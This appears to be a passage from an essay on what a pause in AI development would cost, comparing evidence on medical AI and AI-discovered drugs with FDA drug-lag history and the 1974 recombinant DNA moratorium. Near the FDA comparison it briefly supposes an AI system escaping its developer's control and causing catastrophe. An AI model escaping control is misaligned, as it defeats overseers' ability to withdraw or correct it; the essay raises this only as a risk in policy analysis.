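Some of the best evidence that AI can save lives comes from fairly modest tools. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a randomized trial with nearly 16,000 hospital patients in Taiwan. Software analyzed the patients' electrocardiograms and alerted some of the doctors when a patient seemed at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That is about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, although the range of statistical uncertainty extends from a large benefit to almost none.

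In Sweden, the MASAI trial compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual reading by two radiologists in more than 105,000 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and had 44% fewer scans to read. Finding more cancers isn't always better, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the rate of cancers found between screenings, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial shows that AI can save radiologists a lot of time without making screening worse.

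The evidence for general-purpose models is more limited. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where an OpenAI model checked some clinicians' decisions. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but their patients weren't significantly more likely to feel better afterward. OpenAI helped to run the study, so the results call for some caution.

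AI can also make doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to spot precancerous growths. When these doctors worked without AI, they found a growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using it. This wasn't a randomized trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

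### How far AI-discovered drugs had got

Phase 1 trials of a new drug mainly test its safety, and phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, before phase 3 tests it on many more patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023. Of these, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules but was no better than people at working out which ones would treat a disease.

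Rentosertib is one of the most advanced drugs that AI helped to discover from the start. It is meant to treat a lung disease that often kills within five years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a phase 2 trial in which 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while 17 patients on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug prolongs life.

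In 2025 Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped a treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer-term data failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Later that year Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in phase 3 trials. Its inventors relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree over whether it counts as an AI drug. By the end of 2025 no regulator had approved a new AI-designed molecule.

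AI has had more success in finding new uses for old drugs. Early in the covid pandemic, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, 12% of hospital patients offered baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who received only the usual care. The drug saved lives within a few years of the discovery, partly because doctors already knew it was reasonably safe.

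### Amodei's compressed century

The results so far are tiny compared with what Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That might make most diseases curable within a decade, and he hopes people could live as long as they want.

The period in Amodei's prediction begins only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means something like a country of geniuses in a data center. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. This AI would do nearly everything biologists do, not just analyze data, including inventing new methods and designing experiments for robots or people to carry out.

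Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or money. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that having many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold.

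Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because there are limits to what intelligence can do. Cells take time to grow, and animals and people take time to respond to a treatment. Good data are often missing, and living things are so complicated that it's hard to predict what a change will do. Laws, habits and institutions also slow things down, and nothing can get around the laws of physics. He thinks AI could loosen most of these limits over time, for example by finding laboratory tests that replace some animal experiments.

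He applies the same reasoning to clinical trials. He blames bureaucracy for some of their slowness, but thinks much of it arises because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect any benefit. A drug with a large effect can go faster, as the mRNA vaccines did when regulators approved them in nine months. He is less confident about poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions could keep people from getting treatments that already exist.

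In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty likes Amodei's vision but thinks he pays too little attention to laboratory work. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week. Hundreds of genes in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, still have no known function. Scientists often can't predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. McCarty also quotes a researcher whose team spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining their experiment. A cleverer AI might have guessed this sooner, but only if someone or something had noticed the oily residue in the dish.

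The disagreement affects how much a pause would slow medical progress. If Amodei is right that intelligence is the main shortage, holding back better AI would slow medicine almost in proportion. If McCarty is right, much of the delay comes from slow experiments and poor measurements, which scientists could work on during a pause.

### Existing systems and future ones

The usual proposals for a pause would leave existing systems in use, so their benefits would keep spreading, and the only loss would be what newer systems would have added. Suppose that existing AI would raise a country's output by 1%, 2% and 3% in successive years of a three-year pause, and that with newer systems the gains would have been 1%, 3% and 6%. During the pause, the country would lose 4% of a year's output, which is the difference between the 10% it would have gained with newer systems and the 6% it would still gain.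 Counting every benefit of AI as lost would wrongly put the loss at 10%. Further losses would follow the pause until the country caught up with where it would have been.

Existing AI systems still had plenty of room to spread in 2026. According to Furman, some firms have become less productive for now because their employees are experimenting with AI, most haven't really adopted it, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot. He told 冯 that even if models stopped improving, firms would be using only a small part of what current ones can do. The software, screening tools and drugs behind the best medical results also don't depend on training a larger frontier model.

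He and colleagues offer some support for this view. Developers at their company produced 1.5 times as much three months after adopting AI as they had before, and about twice as much after nine months, which suggests that people need time to learn the tools. But the models improved over the same months, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

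Demirer and colleagues provide better evidence that newer systems matter. Autocomplete raised software releases by about 10%, while all the tools together raised them by 30%. If a pause had frozen coding tools at autocomplete, developers would have missed about two-thirds of that 30% gain. Pausing at today's agents may have a similar effect, since they could look as primitive in four years as autocomplete does now.

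The accelerationist's best reply is that the largest gains may come only from systems that don't exist yet. Amodei's compressed century depends on such systems. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes three scenarios from Anthropic, and the most optimistic one depends on them too. US output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI if AI's effect resembles the internet's, and 8.3% higher if AI can do half of all knowledge work. It is 32.4% higher if AI does nearly all of that work, which assumes systems that can repeatedly improve themselves. Anthropic doesn't present any of these scenarios as a prediction, and the lowest doesn't model a pause. But if the true range is similar, a pause could give up far more than all the gains measured so far.

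Anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that the benefits at stake are certain. A pause would leave most of the measured gains in place, because they come from existing systems, and the gains it would postpone are largely forecasts. A defender of speed can reasonably say that forecasts count too. About 60 million people die each year, so if there were a 10% chance that powerful AI would prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 1.5 million more deaths in expectation. But by the same reasoning, the danger from powerful AI has to count too, even if it is speculative.

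The people who would lose most from a pause may also be those who get sick years later, rather than those who are sick when it happens. Suppose powerful AI would arrive in 2032 and produce its first major cures in 2037. A one-year pause in 2027 would delay those cures to 2038, and the main victims would be people who die in 2037. A patient dying of cancer in 2027 would lose only the help a slightly newer system could have given her that year, which would probably be very little, judging by the drug trials so far.

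## Drug approval in the United States

The harm from delaying AI is hard to measure because most of the benefits a pause would postpone don't exist yet. The effects of delay are easier to study in medicine, because American regulators have often held back drugs that doctors in other countries were already using. Companies can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. For more than fifty years, economists and doctors have tried to count how many people died waiting for the FDA to approve drugs, and how many died because it approved them too soon.

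The FDA makes a Type I error when it approves a drug that doesn't work or does harm, and a Type II error when it withholds a good one. If the agency demands stronger proof, it approves fewer bad drugs but also rejects more good ones. Larger trials can reduce both errors, but everyone the drug would help has to wait longer for the results.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. The drug left more than 10,000 children with severe malformations, often missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it for the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence that it was safe. But the manufacturer had already given it to American doctors for loosely regulated trials, and some of their patients gave birth to babies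 with malformations.

At the time, companies only had to show that a drug was safe, and the FDA had 180 days to object. In 1962 Congress removed that deadline, gave the agency power over clinical trials, and required companies to prove that a drug does what they claim. Economists have criticized this proof of efficacy most, and it had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) traces it to hearings led by Senator Estes Kefauver, where witnesses accused companies of charging high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed the law without the thalidomide scandal.

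### Counting the missing drugs

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of this fall the law had caused, Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without it. He assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, N*, which rises with the number of prescriptions and with spending on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between that number and the number they already have, N:

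New drugs in a year = k(N* − N)

Peltzman estimated k at about 0.67 from data for 1948 to 1962, which meant that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The model projected an average of 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He therefore attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were ineffective. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had misled doctors about their drugs before 1962, doctors would have learned from experience, and demand for those drugs would have fallen faster than demand for drugs approved under the new law. He measured benefits by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. By this measure, patients lost far more by missing out on effective drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight*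 (1976), a magazine profile of Peltzman, reports his estimate of the preventable sickness and death, valued at $300–400 million a year.

The model uses only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In his equation, Peltzman attributes that drop to the market, but chemists may also have been running out of easy discoveries. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, acknowledges that new drugs declined in other countries too. Peltzman can answer that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, which suggests that the law caused much, if not all, of the decline. More seriously, he leaves drug safety out of this calculation, so any disaster like thalidomide that stricter testing prevented doesn't count in the law's favor.

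### The drug lag and beta-blockers

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the two countries in more detail in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973). Between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. People came to call this the drug lag. Wardell thought the additional drugs had caused more side effects in Britain, but that the country had probably lost little from ineffective ones. He later estimated that one British drug, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

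The lag lasted into the 1980s. According to *The drug lag* (1989), 114 new drugs became available first in Britain between 1977 and 1987, and 41 became available first in the United States. Britain's average lead was about five years, roughly twice the American lead. But these counts don't show how many people died from the delay, since many new drugs add little to existing ones.

To estimate deaths from a delay, researchers multiply the number of people who could have taken a drug by how much it would have lowered their risk of dying. Suppose 400,000 people survive a heart attack each year, and a drug lowers their chance of dying in the following year by 2.5 percentage points. Each year without the drug would then result in 10,000 additional deaths.

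Practolol, a beta-blocker (a type of drug that slows the heart and reduces its workload), turned out to be a terrible example. Researchers testing it on 3,038 people recovering from heart attacks had to stop early because it was causing serious damage to the eyes, skin and lining of the abdomen (*Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975)). According to *Testing times*, it became Britain's worst drug disaster of the 1970s. The FDA spared Americans from it by not approving it.

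The case for beta-blockers in general still held, since the researchers thought their findings probably applied to other drugs of the same type. In April 1981 a Norwegian trial of one of these, timolol, reported 98 deaths among patients on the drug and 152 among a similar number on a placebo. The FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors that November. Americans had waited about six years if we count from the practolol trial, or about seven months if we count from the Norwegian one. At 10,000 lives a year, that means 60,000 deaths or roughly 6,000. Which figure is right depends on when the FDA had enough evidence to act, which its critics and defenders dispute.

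Doctors can also use beta-blockers too readily. *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths* (Hawkes, 2013) describes an estimate that up to 10,000 people in the United Kingdom may have died because a guideline recommended these drugs during surgery. The guideline relied heavily on a trial led by a researcher who was later discredited.

### Victims with names and victims without

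*Deadly Overcaution*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, asks how many people died waiting for a newly approved drug that will save lives. Nobody can identify them individually. The parents of a child injured by thalidomide could find out what had happened and demand that someone answer for it. But when a man died of a second heart attack in 1979, neither his widow nor his doctor could know whether timolol would have saved him. Researchers know about such deaths only from the difference in death rates between patients who took the drug and patients who didn't.

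Officials who approve a bad drug can therefore expect much more trouble than officials who delay a good one. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the mid-1970s, conceded that there was a drug lag, according to Time's *Medicine*. In 1974 he complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that hearings to criticize its approvals were too frequent to count.

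Patients can sometimes push the FDA to move faster. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew they were dying and knew which drugs they wanted. The agency later created faster routes to approval for drugs that treat deadly diseases.

### Faster reviews and Vioxx

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 years. They meant this upper limit to favor critics of faster review, so it includes all the harm from those drugs, even though the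 FDA might have approved some of them anyway.

Philipson and colleagues, however, calculated the gains from money rather than by counting patients who lived longer. They estimated that buyers and companies gained between $14 billion and $31 billion from earlier sales, and converted this into years of life at $100,000 each. Without company profits, which made up $7–11 billion of the total, the gain is 70,000 to 200,000 years. Philipson and Sun put the cost of reduced safety at $5.6–16.6 billion at most, a range that implies values of up to $300,000 for a year of life. At that value, the gain to buyers is only 23,000 to 67,000 years, which may be less than the number lost.

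An even bigger problem is that the estimate of the losses probably undercounts deaths from Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, then withdrew because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to the drug, based on reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA. But people don't report most side effects, and few doctors would think to blame a painkiller for an older patient's heart attack. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues used medical records from California instead. They estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease across the country. If 44% of these were fatal, 39,000 to 62,000 people died. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each death meant 16.2 lost years of life, so even the lower figure comes to about 627,000 years,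 twice their highest estimate of the years gained from faster reviews.

A senior FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and the estimate does assume that results from one group of Californians apply to everyone. It's also unclear whether a slower review would have helped, since the FDA might have approved Vioxx a year later. The clearest early warning came after the drug was on sale, from a trial published in 2000 in which more patients had heart attacks on Vioxx than on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart, and it kept selling Vioxx for four more years. Withdrawing it sooner would probably have saved more people than launching it later. According to Time, Wardell and another pharmacologist, Louis Lasagna, recommended in the 1970s that drugs be monitored more closely after approval, because widespread harm had appeared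 only once a drug was on the market.

Vioxx also shows that the victims of a bad drug can be as hard to identify as the victims of the drug lag. Doctors noticed thalidomide's harm because the injuries were rare and striking. Heart attacks are common, so nobody could say which of the Vioxx patients who had one would have been fine without the drug.

### A threshold for each disease

Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial, whether the disease is mild or deadly. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) argue that this threshold should depend on the disease. They look for the threshold and trial size that minimize the expected harm to patients from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones.

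They give each disease a severity between 0 and 1, based on deaths and disability among the people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, and prostate cancer, which many men live with for years, scores 0.05. They set the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 for every disease, the severity of adverse effects from medical treatment in general. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, while rejecting a good drug for prostate cancer is slightly less bad than approving a useless one.

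A trial produces a score that averages 0 if the drug is useless and d if it works, where d grows with the size of the trial. If the drug has a 50% chance of working before the trial begins, the FDA should approve it when the score is higher than

z = d/2 − ln(r)/d

Here r is the harm of rejecting a good drug divided by the harm of approving a bad one. If the two errors are equally harmful, ln(r) is 0 and the passing score is halfway between the two averages. The more harmful it is to reject a good drug, the lower the passing score.

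| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Ratio of harms, r | about 10 | about 0.7 |
| Patients in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Average score if the drug works, d | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Passing score, z | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Chance that a useless drug passes | 27.9% | 1.2% |

The best trial for pancreatic cancer is less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer, because each extra patient delays the drug for everyone else and people with pancreatic cancer have little time to wait. A later version of the analysis, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives the optimal limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug as 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

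I would be wrong to treat these as precise figures.

The threshold for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumption that half of the candidate drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that if 60% worked, the threshold would rise to 51.2%, and more than half of useless drugs would pass. The formula also gives equal weight to a death from a bad drug and a death from the lack of a good one, which ignores any moral difference between killing and letting die.

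A looser threshold might also attract worse drugs. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) examines how companies respond to the FDA's rules, assuming a large trial costs $200 million. At a 2.5% threshold, a company that cares only about its average profit would run a trial of a useless drug if approval were worth more than $8 billion. At 27.9%, about $720 million would be enough. This suggests that the FDA could safely loosen its threshold for less lucrative drugs, because companies have less reason to test useless ones.

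### How far the comparison with AI goes

Governments that regulate AI can also be too strict or too lax, and they could easily overlook the people harmed by a delay. Those people would be even harder to identify than the heart attack patients of the 1970s. Wardell could look at Britain to see which drugs Americans were missing, but if every country paused AI, there would be no other country to compare with. The disease-dependent threshold also supports part of the accelerationist case, because people who are already dying should accept more risk for a chance of a cure. In his 2026 model, Bostrom similarly compares AI with risky surgery.

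The FDA and AI companies have different incentives, though. The FDA earns nothing from a successful drug and gets the blame for a bad one. AI companies largely decide for themselves when to release a system, and they profit from releasing it, so there is less reason to expect them to be too cautious.

Drugs are a close comparison for ordinary AI products, such as software that reads scans, but not for systems that might cause a catastrophe. Merck could take Vioxx off the market, and a company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. But a company might not be able to withdraw a system that had escaped its control, and nobody would be left to withdraw one that had killed everyone. Approving a product early and monitoring it afterward makes sense only if people can survive the first disaster and respond to it.

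A bad drug also mostly harms the people who take it, although thalidomide harmed the children of women who took it. This is why the number of patients cancels out of r in Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula. If a useless drug for pancreatic cancer would inflict its side effects on 300 million Americans instead of the roughly 23,000 who have the disease, r would fall from about 10 to less than 0.001. In a trial of the same size, the acceptable chance of approving a useless drug would drop from 27.9% to about 0.004%.

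With AI, the people at risk might all benefit too, but the harm to each would be death, which has a severity of 1 instead of 0.07. No disease can have a severity above 1, so r could never exceed 1, even if everyone alive were terminally ill.

Drug companies also test their products on consenting volunteers first. AI companies can do the same to find everyday faults, but volunteers can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else. No one can run a trial that compares worlds with and without superintelligence either, so a regulator would have to decide without the kind of score that the FDA's threshold depends on.

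## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the value of waiting to learn

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked everyone in their field to stop some of the experiments that they worried might be dangerous, although nobody had tested the danger.

The worry about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught Mertz on a summer course, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people. Berg saw little danger at first, but he postponed the experiment. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had an easy way to splice genes and copy them in bacteria, and several laboratories were soon planning to use it.

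In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories asked only for caution in putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would suffer. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the new molecules from spreading. It was voluntary, but according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), everyone observed it.

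### From a pause to a slowdown

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a confused and sometimes bad-tempered meeting. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, wanted to end it without the restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning, an overwhelming majority agreed that work should go on with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson and Cohen, who had also signed the letter.

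The pause had lasted about seven months, and a slowdown followed. In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each level with precautions. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as cloning genes for toxins. They wanted the rules to be strictest at first and to change as people learned more.

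The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, adopted the conference's statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the guidelines' four levels of physical protection for laboratories, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out (P4). For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, which the guidelines divided into three levels. At the middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

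The NIH didn't relax these rules much until the end of 1978. In its new guidelines, it suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. By 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated, and high school students did some of them. But Berg and Singer complained that regulators still treated genetically engineered crops more strictly than conventionally bred ones.

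### What scientists learned, and when

The pause itself taught scientists little about the hazards because, as Fredrickson points out, the answers had to come from the experiments they considered too dangerous. But it gave them seven months to plan. At Asilomar, Sydney Brenner promoted the idea of using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and a few participants stayed up that night designing a safer virus. Brenner's idea allowed a lot of research to restart.

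Later work produced better evidence. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't edit out, so bacteria would usually make nothing useful or harmful from a natural animal gene. Two decades after Asilomar, scientists had done millions of experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health.

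With hindsight, the pause was unnecessary. Fredrickson thinks we should judge Asilomar without considering the absence of disasters or the later benefits, because nobody there knew about either. That seems right if we are asking whether the scientists acted reasonably. The outcome does matter when deciding how far to trust experts' fears about untested technologies, but it is only one case.

### Insulin as a test of the cost

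The National Library of Medicine says that the moratorium "slowed progress briefly", and Berg and Singer blame technical difficulties for the late arrival of useful products. Neither measured the delay, and Berg and Singer had both organized the Asilomar conference. Human insulin is a better test because in May 1974, two months before the letter calling for the moratorium, scientists were already talking about making it in bacteria.

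*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) follows three groups that raced to clone the insulin gene. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 (maximum-containment) laboratory, and few existed. Walter Gilbert's Harvard group ended up working on rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977, but with a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The team kept working with the clones after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them. Boyer's new company, Genentech, avoided the problem by having chemists build an insulin gene from scratch. The rules were meant to keep unknown pieces of natural DNA out of bacteria, and an artificial gene contained none.

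Genentech and its partners had bacteria making human insulin by September 1978, and the FDA approved it in October 1982. The drug therefore arrived about eight years after the letter, and the pause accounts for at most seven months of that. Turning the laboratory result into an approved medicine took half of the time. The rules after Asilomar may have delayed insulin more than the pause did. Without them, somebody might have used the natural gene to make it a year or so earlier, though that is a guess. But the rules also pushed Genentech toward using an artificial gene, the method that succeeded first. Arthur Riggs, who worked on that gene, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

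Even a two-year delay would probably have killed few people, because diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle. Growth hormone is a more troubling example. Until 1985, doctors treated children who lacked it with hormone from the glands of human corpses, and contaminated batches gave more than 200 people worldwide a fatal brain disease. Genentech's version, made in bacteria, carried no such risk and went on sale that year. If the pause or the rules delayed it by even a few months, some children may have received infected hormone as a result, though nobody could identify them, just as nobody could identify the heart patients harmed by the wait for timolol.

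Recombinant DNA research didn't collapse after the pause, as wolajacy fears AI research might. But molecular biologists relied mostly on government grants, which continued, while AI companies need investors. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability might be extended. So uncertainty about future rules can discourage people from developing a technology even if nobody bans it.

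### Who made the decision

Berg chose the people who came to Asilomar. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the field wisely by themselves. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

The agenda was also narrow. Yi reports that David Baltimore began the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to talk about the social effects of genetic engineering, but didn't. Berg and Singer say the agenda was deliberately narrow because there was little time and such uses seemed remote in 1975.

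That is a fair reason for leaving out human genetic engineering, but money was already an immediate concern. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their splicing methods. Some of Stanford's biochemists worried about how this would look, and Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety.

An exchange at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, shows why it matters who takes part in such decisions. Francis Black, a Yale scientist, said that if five or ten people died in the search for a cure for cancer, the lives saved might justify it. Watson was less willing to accept this, because the dead might be people who had nothing to do with the research. Nobody was there to speak for cancer patients or for people who lived near the laboratories, so leaving out the public could have biased the decision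 either way. The scientists wanted to get back to work, but they also feared lawsuits and legislation. Lawyers described both at the later Asilomar meeting, and Fredrickson says their talks made the scientists more determined to finish with an agreement.

Critics still dispute the precedent. *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' freedom for a while but eventually made people distrust them. The anniversary meeting, in February 2025, was meant to be different. It opened on the beach with a mock burial of the 1975 conference, according to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. About 300 people attended, and Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists biological weapons, AI and synthetic cells among the subjects. But an attendee quoted by the campaign site GMWatch said most participants worked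 in biotechnology.

The 2025 meeting produced no joint statement, as Inf'OGM, a group critical of genetic engineering, pointed out. Participants instead wrote separate "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. One person told Michigan Public (2025) that researchers shouldn't decide alone, but that gene-editing tools had become so cheap and common that it was hard to imagine another Asilomar. The critics of 1975 have a good case, but a process open to everyone would almost certainly have taken longer than the seven months a small group of specialists took to end the pause.

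### When waiting is worth the cost

Economists can judge whether a pause like this is worthwhile by considering its option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. The French economist Claude Henry introduced the idea in 1974, the year of the moratorium, as did Arrow and Fisher in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Both papers dealt with choices such as whether to build on wild land. The OECD calls it quasi-option value, meaning the value of the information we gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

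Suppose a town could flood a valley to make a reservoir, which would be worth 20 this decade and 20 the next. There is a 25% chance that a plant in the valley contains a drug that would be worth 120 next decade. Flooding would destroy the plant forever. By the end of this decade, botanists will know whether the plant contains the drug.

If the town floods the valley now, it gains 40 and loses 30 in expectation (25% of 120), so flooding is worth 10. If the town waits, it gets nothing this decade. There is then a 75% chance that it learns the plant is useless and builds the reservoir for a gain of 20, and a 25% chance that it learns the drug exists and leaves the valley alone. Waiting is worth 15 (75% of 20), so the town should wait, even though flooding now would be better than never flooding.

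Suppose the botanists had only a 50% chance of getting an answer, with every other number unchanged. Without an answer, flooding next decade would gain 20 and lose 30, so the town would leave the valley alone and gain nothing. Waiting would then be worth only 7.5, so the town should flood the valley now.

| | Flood now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The botanists will certainly get an answer | 10 | 15 |
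| They have a 50% chance of getting one | 10 | 7.5 |
| They will certainly get one, and the town could drain the valley and recover the plant | 35 | 15 |

The last row shows why irreversibility matters. If the town could undo the flooding, it would enjoy the reservoir for a decade and keep it only if the plant turned out to be useless. Businesses face the same kind of choice. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares option value with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment, in which a company may sensibly postpone building a profitable factory if it couldn't get its money back.

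Delay also causes irreversible losses, since a patient who dies during a pause can't use a cure that comes afterward. The 20 that the town gives up this decade includes those losses. But a pause is a policy that a government can end, whereas human extinction is permanent.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. Misuse of the new one might cause a disaster. If that happens, some sectors can go back to the old technology, but others are stuck with the new one and the harm it does. As years pass without a disaster, people come to believe that one is less likely.

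A sector should adopt the new technology when a year's gain from using it exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. Suppose a sector produces 1 a year with the old technology and 2 with the new one, so a year's gain is 1. Each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck with the new technology and causes harm of 3 a year. After the disaster, the sector would lose 1 a year overall, and the loss would grow as the technology became more powerful.

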